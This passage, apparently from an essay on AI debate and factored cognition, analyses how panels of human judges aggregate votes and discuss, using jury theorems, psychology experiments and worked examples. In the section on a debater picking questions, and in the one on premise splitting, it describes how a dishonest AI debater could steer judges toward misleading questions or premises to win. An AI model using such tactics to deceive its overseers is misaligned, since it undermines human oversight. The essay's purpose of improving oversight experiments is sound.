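People were much more accurate when they could see the model's work. In ten of the twelve comparisons, they were also more accurate than the outputs they had read, so they weren't simply copying. But the third level was worse than the second in three of the four rows, which counts against the idea that each extra level makes judging easier. The experiment also didn't compare these human results with a vote of equal effort.

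The answers and critiques in these experiments contained honest mistakes but no deliberate attempts to mislead. A dishonest debater would write a critique designed to draw attention to the wrong step, so the results are more relevant to checking well-meant work than to judging a debate.

### Lost context or poor training

Some of the errors in Ought's experiments clearly show what judges lose when they see only a fragment of a text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations from the review described them as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which could fit teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, as anyone who read the whole review would know, because it says that one of them has finished college. But the evidence was scattered, and the second expert couldn't find a short quotation that disproved the claim.

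In another review, a paragraph describes a series of small humiliations in the life of a woman called Ruth. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable, and readers pick this up without being able to point to where. Much practical skill is also tacit, meaning that people use it without putting it into words, so a worker may not know what to pass on. Engineers sceptical of factored cognition similarly point out that colleagues constantly explain their parts of a project to each other, and that the best solution to a problem in one part may be to change another.

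The usual reply, that the workers lacked practice and good tools, has some merit. Relay players often tried to solve as much as they could, and Ought found that they needed several attempts to learn to make things easier for the next person instead. Better tools might also prevent some errors that look like lost context. If the second expert could have written "one of the activists is a college graduate" and supported it separately, judges might have rejected the high-school claim. Ought proposed this change but hadn't tested it. AI workers would also have some advantages, since identical copies don't differ in skill and developers could train them all in the same method.

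The trouble with this reply is that it can explain any failure, because people could always have had more training. To test it, an experimenter has to fix the amount of practice in advance and choose people who have already solved similar problems alone. They could then work on the same set of problems, for the same total time, in one of five randomly assigned conditions:

1. One person works without interruption.
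2. One person works in ten-minute sittings on different days, with only written notes to go on.
3. People new to the method take ten-minute turns.
4. A practised team takes ten-minute turns.
5. A practised team takes ten-minute turns and answers subquestions written by an expert.

Suppose one person working without interruption solves 80% of the problems, and one person who is interrupted solves 70%. A team of beginners solves 20%, a practised team 45%, and a practised team given good subquestions 65%. Splitting the work among beginners then lowers the score by 60 percentage points. Practice recovers 25 of them and good subquestions another 20, so not knowing what to ask was nearly as big a problem as inexperience. Interruption could account for 10 of the remaining 15 points, since it lowers a single person's score by that much. If practice had recovered almost nothing, lack of training would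 look like a weak explanation for the beginners' low score. Testing the effect of better software requires a separate comparison between equally practised teams using the old and new versions.

An expert who has already solved the problem may give away the solution through the choice of subquestions. The fifth condition therefore estimates how well a team could do with ideal subquestions, not with ones it had to find itself. For claim trees, the experimenter should also show some judges one step, others the whole tree and others the whole review. Comparing the first two groups measures how much judges lose by seeing only one step, and comparing the last two measures how much they lose because of what the tree leaves out.

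## Combining separate votes

Every judge on a panel can see the whole question, so no one loses context the way people working on fragments do. Each judge gives a separate verdict, and an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote, combines them. Whether the panel does better than a single judge depends on how good the judges are and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

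The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of *n* judges picks the correct answer with the same probability *p*. The judges also err independently, so learning that one was wrong tells you nothing about whether another was. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

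*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up the terms from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*.

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With seven judges the majority is right 71.0% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time.

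Under the theorem, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows if *p* is more than ½. If *p* is less than ½, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. When each judge is right 45% of the time, a majority of three is right 42.5% of the time, and a majority vote among seven is right 39.2% of the time. An experimenter can't tell from the votes alone whether *p* is above or below ½, which is another reason to use questions with known answers.

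### Correlated error

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Judges who never see each other's votes can still make the same mistake if something influences them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists such influences as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat. Judges of a debate usually share evidence because they have read the same transcript.

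Suppose every judge is right 75% of the time on 70% of the questions and only 25% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Average reliability is still 60%. But the majority vote of three judges is now right only 63.8% of the time, and that of seven judges 67.2%. No panel can exceed 70%, because a very large panel gets almost all of the straightforward questions right and almost all of the misleading ones wrong.

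This much correlation is easy to overlook, because two judges are both wrong on 21% of the questions, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. But an experimenter who assumed independence would expect a panel of 101 judges to be 98% accurate. To detect the correlation, the experimenter needs many judges on each question. If errors were independent, about 60% of the judges would be right on each question, but here the share would be near 75% on some questions and near 25% on others.

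In the extreme case, the judges always agree and extra votes add nothing. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* simulated groups whose members all consulted the same clues in the same order, and found that a group of 100 was no more accurate than one member. The timing of votes also matters. In a model of people who decide at different speeds, *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* found that even modest correlation between people's information can make the majority vote of the earliest deciders less accurate than one person chosen at random. Experimenters should therefore be wary of closing a question as soon as the first few verdicts arrive.

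Treating straightforward and misleading questions separately does not make Condorcet's theorem apply to both. In the example, errors are independent within each kind, but the judges are worse than chance on the misleading questions, which violates the theorem's other condition. Dietrich (2008) argues more generally that no way of defining the probabilities justifies both conditions at once.

A weaker theorem still holds if judges only tend to be competent, meaning that they are 75% reliable at least as often as they are 25% reliable, 60% at least as often as 40%, and so on (Dietrich and List, 2026, *Collective intelligence through aggregation*). Larger panels are then at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy usually has a ceiling below 100%. For yes-or-no questions, the ceiling is the share of questions on which the evidence favours the correct answer, plus half the share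 on which it favours neither.

### When a small panel does better

In the example above, adding judges always helps a little, because 75% and 25% are equally far from 50%. Otherwise the best panel may be quite small. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, examined this with simulations and mathematics, and published the full study in 2018. In the lecture *Social learning strategies* (2017), Galesic gives estimates for real experts. Election forecasters were right 88% of the time on easy questions and 34% on difficult ones, and the corresponding figures in medicine were 81% and 41%. If 70% of the questions are easy, majorities would be right this often:

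| Judges | 75% and 25% | Elections, 88% and 34% | Medicine, 81% and 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 63.8% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 65.9% | 75.6% | 76.5% |
| 7 | 67.2% | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| 9 | 68.0% | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Very many | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Five election forecasters voting together already get 98.6% of the easy questions right, so a bigger panel can gain very little there. On the difficult questions they are right 22% of the time, because a random group of five sometimes includes at least three of the minority who answer correctly. That minority almost never makes up most of a very large panel. The small panel's advantage on difficult questions comes from chance rather than insight, so another five forecasters might well give a different answer.

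This advantage requires that the panel choose between answers by majority vote, that its members be selected at random, and that nobody know in advance which questions are difficult. Judges must also be further above 50% on the easy questions than below it on the difficult ones. Galesic adds that the average judge must be better than chance, but this isn't always enough. For example, if only 30% of questions are easy and judges are right 90% of the time on those and 40% on the others, one judge is right 55% of the time and a panel of three is right 53.8% of the time. When a group instead averages estimates of a quantity, such as the weight of an ox, larger groups do better as long as their members are diverse.

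In *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, Kao and Couzin (2014) reached a related result with models of animal groups, such as fish choosing between two feeding sites. Each animal follows either a cue it observes independently or one that the whole group observes. In a debate, suppose that each judge relies on their own reading of the arguments with probability 60%, and that this reading is right 75% of the time. Otherwise the judge relies on a striking quotation that everyone has seen, which points to the correct answer on 60% of the questions. One judge is then right 69% of the time and a majority of seven is right 75% of the time, but a very large panel is right only 60% of the time.

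The quotation determines the large panel's verdict even though only 40% of the judges use it. When the quotation misleads, the majority is correct only if more than half of the whole panel reaches the right answer from their own reading, and here only 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, do. A panel of seven still has a 39% chance of a correct majority in that case.

Kao and Couzin found that accuracy rises steadily with group size in only 31% of the combinations of cues and habits they considered in this model. That isn't an estimate of how often it happens in real life, because they count every combination as equally common. Their other model has a single cue whose reliability varies, as in the 75% and 25% example. In that model, either one animal or a very large group usually did best, and a moderate group did best in only a small part of the range. But Galesic's figures for elections, medicine, economics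 and general knowledge all meet her conditions for moderate groups to do best.

The evidence for small panels is therefore mainly mathematical, based on calculations with some realistic numbers. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, recommends about five to seven members, and she recommends five to nine in her lecture. The exact number matters little, since accuracy differs by only about one point between five and nine judges in both the elections and the medicine examples, a difference few experiments could detect. An experimenter with 35 judges will probably learn more by assigning five to each of seven questions than by assigning all of them to one.

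### When a debater picks the questions

The share of misleading questions has been fixed so far, but in a debate the dishonest side can influence it by choosing which claims to make and which of the opponent's claims to dispute. Suppose a skilled liar raises the share from 30% to 60%, and each judge is still right 75% of the time on ordinary questions and 25% on misleading ones. A single judge is now right 45% of the time overall, three judges 43.1%, seven 41.4%, and a very large panel 40%. Adding judges therefore lowers accuracy, although it raised accuracy when the share was 30%. If the liar can find a misleading question every time, one judge is right 25% of the time and a panel of seven only 7%.

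A large panel also rewards the liar more reliably for finding questions that let it fool most judges. A trick that fools 55% of individual judges would fool the majority of a 101-judge panel about 84% of the time. An AI system trained to win against the panel would therefore get a clearer signal that the trick works.

The honest debater can also steer the debate towards claims that people judge correctly, so the share of misleading questions won't necessarily rise. Which side has more control depends on the rules and the debaters' skill, and an experiment can't measure this if the researcher picks every question. Such an experiment estimates a panel's accuracy on typical questions, but a system in training may spend much of its time on unusual ones. A better test would let the debaters choose which claim the panel votes on.

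### Giving some votes more weight

Majority voting treats all judges as equally good. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the best judge would do better alone.

If the experimenter knows each judge's reliability *p*, a better rule is to weight each judge's vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and choose the answer with the larger total. This rule is optimal if judges err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each judge is equally reliable whichever answer is true. It follows from Bayes' theorem, because a judge with reliability *p* is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to vote for an answer if it's correct as if it's wrong. For independent judges these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

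With natural logarithms, the 90% judge has a weight of 2.20 and a 60% judge has a weight of 0.41, so the better judge outvotes five of the others but not six. A judge who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right 40% of the time has a negative weight, so their vote for one answer counts in favour of the other.

In practice, nobody knows *p* exactly. The experimenter can estimate it from a judge's past accuracy, but a short record can be very misleading. Among 100 judges who are each really right 60% of the time, about five would get at least nine out of ten practice questions right. If the experimenter used those scores as *p*, each of the five would get more than five times the proper weight. The experimenter can reduce the problem by using more practice questions and by moving each judge's estimated reliability part of the way towards the group's average.

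A simpler approach is to pick several of the best judges and weight their judgments equally. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick examined 90 existing datasets and found that averaging the estimates of five people with good recent records worked well in a wide range of settings. These small groups benefit from leaving out weaker judges, whereas Galesic's small panels benefit from random selection. Mannes and his colleagues studied numerical estimates rather than verdicts on arguments.

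Neither approach removes correlated error. If two judges always vote the same way, they provide one judge's worth of evidence, but the formula counts that evidence twice. A judge's good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence that the judge won't be fooled by a misleading one.

Judges may also give probabilities instead of votes. If five judges put the chance that a claim is true at 55%, 60%, 60%, 65% and 1%, the average is 48% and the median is 60%. A panel that accepts claims above 50% would then reject this one because of a single judge if it used the average, but accept it if it used the median. Dietrich and List prefer the median partly because a judge can't pull it towards their own view by exaggerating. But the judge who says 1% may have noticed a sentence that disproves the claim, and the median would be the same if that judge had said 50%.

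### Confidence and confident errors

Stated confidence has an advantage over past accuracy because it can vary from question to question. If judges who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time, the experimenter can use 80% as *p* in the formula. Overconfidence, which Michael and colleagues found in their debates, makes the weights less accurate. Treating a judge who is right 88% of the time as 95% reliable gives the vote about 1.5 times the weight it should have. This matters most when some judges are more overconfident than others, because the verdict depends on the relative weights.

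A more serious problem is that people can be surest when they are wrong. Asher Koriat had people answer questions with two options and say how confident they were. He then paired them without letting them talk and took the more confident member's answer. This gave better answers than the pair's better member did on questions that most people tended to get right, but following confidence made the result worse on questions that most people tended to get wrong. In his studies, confidence was related to how popular an answer was, and it indicated the correct answer only when the popular answer was correct.

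Suppose the people who choose the popular answer are always more confident than the others. On a question that 70% of people get right, the more confident member of a random pair is right 91% of the time, because both members have to be wrong for the pair to fail. On a question that 70% get wrong, the pair is right only 9% of the time, compared with 30% for one person. If 70% of the questions are ones that most people get right, following the more confident member still helps on average, since pairs are right 66% of the time and individuals 58%. But it makes results much worse on the questions that most people get wrong, which are the ones a dishonest debater would look for.

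Weighting votes by confidence should help when judges are sure because they noticed something that others missed, such as a contradiction between two quotations. It should do harm when they are sure because a wrong answer is familiar or was argued well. An experimenter can find out which is more common by separating the questions that most judges got right from those that most got wrong. If the minority is less confident than the majority even on questions where the minority is correct, confidence weights will make the panel's worst mistakes harder to correct. The experimenter should also set the weights on one group of questions and test them on another, because the weights may otherwise fit chance patterns in the data.

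### Asking what others will answer

Another substitute uses judges' expectations about each other. Rome is slightly farther north than New York, but many people think the opposite because New York's winters are colder. Someone who knows the right answer probably also knows that it surprises people, so they have more reason to expect disagreement than someone who says New York.

Dražen Prelec and his colleagues turned this into a voting rule. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each option. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 65% choose New York and 35% choose Rome, but the average prediction was 80% for New York and 20% for Rome. The rule picks Rome, the minority answer, because it got a larger share than predicted.

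This method can correct an error that most judges share, which a larger panel or confidence weights would not do reliably. It works only if some judges know the right answer and realise that others will miss it. A judge who sees through a debater's trick may well expect it to fool others, but if it fools every judge, the method has no correct votes to identify. And a judge who is right for a reason that seems obvious may expect everyone else to agree, which makes the correct answer look less surprising than it should.

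### The discursive dilemma

Votes can also contradict each other when a panel judges several connected claims. Return to the dinner party, where the nephew says he was listening to the radio while someone emptied the safe. The debater accusing him argues that he lied about his evening, and that if he lied, he took the money. Three judges vote on both premises and on the conclusion:

| | He lied | If he lied, he took the money | He took the money |
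|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. Judge 2 thinks the nephew lied to hide a love affair, and Judge 3 thinks he told the truth. But the panel accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Averages and medians of numerical estimates can contradict each other in a similar way.

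A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem entirely. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more claims are connected like this, no rule can meet six modest-looking requirements together:

- It works for any set of consistent individual views.
- Its verdicts are always consistent.
- It treats all judges equally.
- It doesn't favour one position over another when the group is divided between two.
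- It decides each claim only from the votes on that claim.
- Its verdict doesn't change when one more judge comes to agree with it.

When a panel judges an argument claim by claim, it usually votes on the premises and then derives the conclusion from the results, which drops the requirement to decide each claim separately. The alternative is to vote only on the conclusion. Suppose three independent judges are each right 70% of the time about each of two premises, and accept the conclusion only if they accept both. If both premises are true, voting on the premises correctly accepts the argument 61.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for voting on the conclusion. If only one premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, and voting on the premises correctly rejects the argument 83.1% of the time, compared with 88.6% for voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises is therefore much better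 at accepting good arguments but somewhat worse at rejecting bad ones.

The comparison changes if a dishonest debater designs the argument. The debater could use five premises, each rejected by a different fifth of the judges. Every premise would pass with 80% of the vote, although no judge believes the whole argument. The judges who object to a premise may be the only ones who know enough to see what is wrong with it. Dietrich and List also point out that the result depends on which claims count as premises, and in a debate the debaters often decide that.

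Ought's film-review experiment also derived its verdicts from votes on individual steps, but each judge saw only one step, so none could report accepting every step while doubting the conclusion. An experimenter can look for this conflict by asking one group of judges about every premise and the conclusion, then comparing both the verdict derived from the premise votes and the direct vote on the conclusion with the known answer. A second group should judge the conclusion without seeing the premises, because seeing them may change what judges think of it.

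## Letting a group discuss before it answers

Judges who vote separately can't correct each other. If only one of five judges notices that the nephew's radio needed electricity, the other four outvote her. If they talk first, she can point to the power cut, and the others can check the two sentences. Discussion also lets people put together facts that meant little to any of them alone.

Discussion removes the independence that majority voting relies on. Afterward, all five judges may repeat the mistake of whoever sounded most certain, and their votes then provide about as much information as a single vote.

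### When one member has the right answer

In 1973 the psychologist James Davis proposed a way to describe how a group gets from its members' first answers to a joint one. His social decision schemes give, for each number *r* of members who start out right, the probability *d*ᵣ that the group ends up right. If each of *n* members would solve the problem alone with probability *p*, independently of the others, the group's chance of success is

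*P* = Σ C(*n*, *r*) *p*ʳ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ *d*ᵣ, adding up the terms from *r* = 0 to *r* = *n*.

Under the scheme "truth wins", one member with the right answer is enough. The group fails only if every member would have failed, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Under "truth-supported wins", that member needs a second one who also has the answer, which lowers the chance to 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Under "majority wins", more than half the members have to start out right. For a group of four, the schemes predict these success rates:

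| Scheme | Right members needed | If 10% solve it alone | If 50% solve it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 | 34% | 94% |
| Truth-supported wins | 2 | 5% | 69% |
| Majority wins | 3 | 0.4% | 31% |

The gap between 34% and 5% comes from groups in which exactly one person has the answer. With a 10% solving rate, that happens in 29% of groups, and whether those groups answer correctly depends on whether that person can convince the other three.

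Whether one member with the right answer can convince the group depends mostly on how demonstrable the answer is. *Group Cognition* (Levine and Smith, 2013), a review of research on group problem solving, reports that one correct member is enough on problems such as algebra, where the others can follow the solution once they hear it ("truth wins"). On vocabulary, general knowledge and analogy problems, she usually needs the support of a second member ("truth-supported wins"). If she claims to know what an obscure word means, the others can't work out whether she is right, but they are more likely to believe her if someone else agrees.

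On questions without a demonstrable answer, such as many that juries decide, the larger faction tends to win, for reasons that don't depend on whether it is right. It has more arguments and more speaking time, and it can make dissent unpleasant. People in the minority also start to doubt themselves, and a group that wants to finish can agree sooner by adopting the majority's view.

Experimenters can use the schemes as benchmarks. They can measure how often people solve a problem alone, then calculate how often a group would solve it if the group only recognised correct answers that its members already had. A group that does better than "truth wins" has found answers that none of its members would have found alone.

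### Groups on the card task

Peter Wason's selection task is a good test because few people solve it alone, but the answer is easy to explain. In a common version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards you have to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people choose E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers.

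In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this task to 143 college students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards. The others worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups chose correctly. Based on the 9% individual rate, truth wins predicts 38% for groups of five and 43% for groups of six, far below the actual result. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups had reasoned together instead of copying one member or giving in to pressure.

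The solving rate for individuals is uncertain, though, because 9% is only three of 32 people. Truth wins would predict 75% if about 21 to 24% of students could solve the task alone, and it would then be unusual but possible for only three of 32 to succeed. Other experiments on the task found smaller gains. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu reported 9% for individuals and 50% for groups, and Hugo Mercier and colleagues reported 20% and 63%. With a 20% solving rate, truth wins predicts 59% for groups of four and 67% for groups of five, so groups could reach 63% without members reasoning their way to anything new.

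Mathematical puzzles provide further evidence that groups can do better than their best member. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) describes a code-breaking task in which players work out which letter stands for which number by proposing equations. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) also found that groups of three did better than the best individuals on a similar puzzle. In both studies, players could check their ideas with arithmetic.

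Groups may be better at rejecting wrong answers than at recognising right ones. Patrick Laughlin, who drew the distinction between intellective and judgemental tasks, often had groups guess the rule behind a sequence of playing cards, such as "diamonds". Members first wrote down their own guesses, then agreed on a joint guess and chose a card to test it. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with four people working separately on rule-finding problems. The groups did about as well as the second-best individual at finding the correct rule, as truth-supported wins would predict, and as well as the best individual at avoiding implausible rules.

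This difference makes sense because one card that breaks a proposed rule is enough to refute it, but several rules may fit all the cards played so far. The group then has to choose between them without proof, and Levine and Smith report that groups often do this by counting supporters. A correct rule still tends to win, because later cards never contradict it. In debates, however, the judges may not get any more evidence after they start to talk.

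### What groups leave unsaid

Someone who holds a decisive fact may also never mention it. Suppose six clues in the dinner-party case point to the nephew and four to the butler. All three members of a group know the four clues about the butler, and each also knows two clues about the nephew that the others don't. Everyone starts out suspecting the butler because each person knows four clues against him and only two against the nephew, although together they have better evidence against the nephew. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

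Chance alone leads the group to discuss more of the clues against the butler than against the nephew. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning each clue they know. A clue that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, while a clue that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. On average, the group hears 2.6 of the four clues against the butler and 1.8 of the six against the nephew. Afterwards, a typical member knows about 3.2 clues against the nephew and all four against the butler.

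Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated the problem in 1985 by asking groups of students to choose between candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information among members to form a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups tended to decide better when they mentioned more of their unshared facts.

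Chance is only part of the cause, because groups are also more likely to repeat a shared fact than an unshared one after someone has mentioned it. According to Levine and Smith, this happens because shared facts are easier to remember and because other members can confirm them, which makes the facts and the people who mention them seem more reliable. Some researchers put more weight on the opinions people bring to the discussion. A member who already suspects the butler may mention the clues that support this suspicion and leave out the others.

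Groups focus less on shared facts when members know who is an expert on what, when members believe the problem has a demonstrably correct answer, or when a leader repeats unshared facts. Longer discussions also help, perhaps because the group eventually runs out of shared facts to mention.

Judges who have read the same debate have mostly the same facts, but they may have noticed different things. If only one judge noticed the words "plug-in radio", she is in much the same position as someone who holds an unshared clue, except that the others can look up the words in the transcript. If an experimenter gives each judge a different part of the evidence, the other judges can't check what she noticed, and the discussions will probably be worse.

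### Seeing answers without hearing reasons

People's estimates can become less independent even without discussion. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise each estimate over five rounds. Between rounds, some saw the average of the others' estimates, some saw every estimate, and a comparison group saw neither. Among people who saw either, estimates moved closer together and confidence rose, but the average estimate didn't become more accurate.

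Suppose, for example, that the true value is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 150. Their average is 105. If each moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 87.5, 97.5, 107.5 and 127.5, and the average is still 105. After two more such rounds, every guess lies between 100.6 and 110.6. The four people now nearly agree, but the true value is outside the range of their answers, so someone who relied on that range would be worse informed than before.

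The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance, a measure of how spread out they are. In the example, the first round of revisions lowers the average squared error from 900 to 244 and the variance from 875 to 219, so the squared error of the average guess stays at 25. An experimenter who looked only at individual accuracy would report a large improvement, even though the average guess was no more accurate than before.

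Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that discussion made a crowd's answers more accurate. They asked a live crowd of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer, and finally gave individual estimates again. The average of four group answers, representing 20 people, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial estimates.

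The two results are compatible, because the experiments differed in at least two ways. People in the 2018 crowd could explain their answers, so someone with a good method of estimating the tower's height could teach it to the other four. The crowd was also split into many groups that didn't hear each other's discussions, so errors could still cancel between groups. Some of the benefit may also have come from groups discarding absurd guesses, which distort an average. Discarding them would help less with a choice between two answers, where no guess can be extreme.

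### Facts about politics

Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, tested discussion on true-or-false statements. In 2019, 250 University of Pittsburgh students judged statements about politics and general knowledge. Half of the 32 statements were claims by politicians, which the researchers scored using verdicts from the fact-checking website PolitiFact.

Each student first privately reported the probability that a statement was true. Groups of five then decided by majority vote, and each member earned a dollar if the group was right. In some sessions, members could exchange typed messages for up to three minutes before voting, while in others they just voted. Groups changed after every statement, and nobody learned the correct answers along the way, so students couldn't discover whose opinion to trust. At the end, they saw how their group had voted and reported a probability again.

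Discussion raised the groups' accuracy from 53% to 60% overall, but the effect depended on the statement. Burdea and Woon called a statement easy if more than 60% of students leaned the right way in private, and hard if fewer than 40% did. The percentages of correct votes and correct group decisions were as follows:

| Statements | Individual votes, no discussion | Individual votes after discussion | Group decisions, no discussion | Group decisions after discussion |
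|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

Discussion helped groups most on statements that individuals tended to get wrong, and hurt them on statements that individuals tended to get right. On the easy statements, individual votes were slightly more accurate after discussion, even though group decisions were less accurate.

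Discussion made individual votes more accurate but majority votes less accurate, and lost independence can explain this. Without discussion, 15 to 20% of votes were unanimous, and with it 65 to 70% were. If five people each vote correctly 77% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 92% of the time, which matches the groups that didn't discuss. With discussion, individual accuracy rose to 81%. Independent votes at that accuracy would have given a correct majority 95% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%, close to that of a single voter. The better individual votes added about 3 points to the majority's accuracy, and the lost independence subtracted about 12.

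Losing independence helps on hard statements because, when voters are usually wrong, a majority of independent voters is wrong even more often than a single voter. Five independent voters who were each right 44% of the time would reach a correct majority 39% of the time, and the groups reached one 44% of the time. Most of the groups' improvement from 22% therefore came from better individual votes. This arithmetic is rough because it treats all statements of the same kind as equally difficult.

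Burdea and Woon hadn't expected discussion to harm groups. They suggest that back-and-forth reasoning causes doubt and confusion when people have few gaps in their knowledge. Groups in which a larger share of the messages responded to earlier ones tended to make worse decisions on easy statements and better ones on medium statements. But confusion can't be the whole explanation, because individual votes on easy statements didn't get worse.

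The discussions were uneven. One group discussed the false claim that the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States had risen since 2007. Its whole conversation consisted of four members each writing that they had said "true" or thought so. Groups that could talk always rejected the false claim that Rome hosted the first modern Olympics in 1896, perhaps because one member who remembered Athens was enough. But discussion lowered group accuracy to zero on a senator's claim that 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks for gun buyers, which PolitiFact had rated true.

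Groups did about 28 percentage points better when their most talkative member had started out right, and the difference was similar for their most confident member. After accounting for these members, the total number who had started out right made little difference. But the students weren't assigned to talk a lot, and people may talk more when they know something useful, so the results don't show that silencing talkative members would improve a group.

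Burdea and Woon describe their comparison of easy and hard statements as exploratory, because they couldn't know beforehand which statements students would find hard. When they analysed politicians' claims and the other facts separately, the benefit of discussion on hard statements was significant only for the politicians' claims, and the harm on easy ones only for the other facts. An overseer also couldn't use the rule "discuss only the hard questions" without knowing which questions most people get wrong. People's own sense of difficulty might be a substitute, but a misleading question can feel easy.

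An experiment by Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2019), which Burdea and Woon discuss, found nearly the opposite pattern when people learned how others had answered but couldn't talk to them. Seeing those answers helped on questions that most people got right and hurt on the rest. When people share only their answers, the popular answer gains support whether it is right or wrong. Someone with an unpopular but correct answer needs a chance to give reasons.

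### Jurors who speak only to disagree

Reasons can mislead too, if people hear only some of them. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) presents a mathematical model of jurors who choose between two options. Of the *m* pieces of evidence, more than half (ℓ) support the correct option. Each juror starts with *k* pieces drawn at random and favours whichever option has more support among the pieces they know. The group's verdict is the majority view.

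Jurors who agree with the majority see no reason to speak. Those who disagree reveal all their private evidence for their side, everyone takes it into account, and the group votes again. This continues until nobody disagrees or the dissenters have nothing new to add. Nobody lies, but each juror reveals only evidence that supports their current view.

Suppose five pieces of evidence support the correct option and four support the wrong one, and each of three jurors knows three pieces. Two jurors each know two pieces for the correct option and one for the wrong option, so the majority starts out favoring the correct option. The third juror knows two other pieces for the wrong option and reveals them. The first two now each know three pieces for the wrong option and two for the correct one, so they change sides. With all three agreeing on the wrong option, the discussion ends.

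Bauer and Haret work out when this happens in very large groups, assuming that *k* is odd so that no juror starts undecided. With 100 pieces of evidence, 60 of them for the correct option, the first majority is almost certainly right. The minority then reveals all 40 pieces for the wrong option. What follows depends on how much each juror knew at the start:

- **Up to 40 pieces:** nobody can know more than 40 pieces for the correct option, so nobody still supports it. The discussion ends with the wrong verdict.
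- **From 41 to 63 pieces:** the majority switches to the wrong option, but a few well-informed jurors hold out. They are now the dissenters, so they reveal the 60 pieces for the correct option and everyone switches back.
- **69 pieces or more:** most jurors know enough to keep supporting the correct option, and the verdict never changes.

In general, discussion fails in this model, and voting without talking would be better, if *k* is no larger than *m* − ℓ, the number of pieces of evidence that support the wrong option. Bauer and Haret admit that this is perhaps the more realistic case, since voters would otherwise have to know a lot before they start. When the evidence is fairly balanced, each voter has to know almost half of the pieces for discussion to work.

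In the middle case, stopping after one round is dangerous because the group has heard the argument for the wrong option but not the reply. Bauer and Haret therefore favour procedures that let people answer each other for as long as they have something new to say.

Discussion can also succeed when the correct option starts out less popular. In simulations where jurors were somewhat less likely to find evidence for the correct option, its supporters often began in the minority. They therefore spoke first, and their evidence usually decided the outcome. This agrees with the Pittsburgh result that discussion helps when most people start out wrong, although the Pittsburgh students shared much more than evidence for one side.

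The model leaves out most of what makes real discussion difficult. Its jurors believe everything they hear, give every piece of evidence the same weight, and never notice that they have heard only one side, whereas a real juror might ask why nobody has spoken for the other option. But the model does show a weakness in group discussion that an experimenter can fix. If every juror had to reveal all their evidence, including the pieces against their own view, a large group would see all 100 pieces and choose correctly however little each member knew.

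### Setting up the discussion

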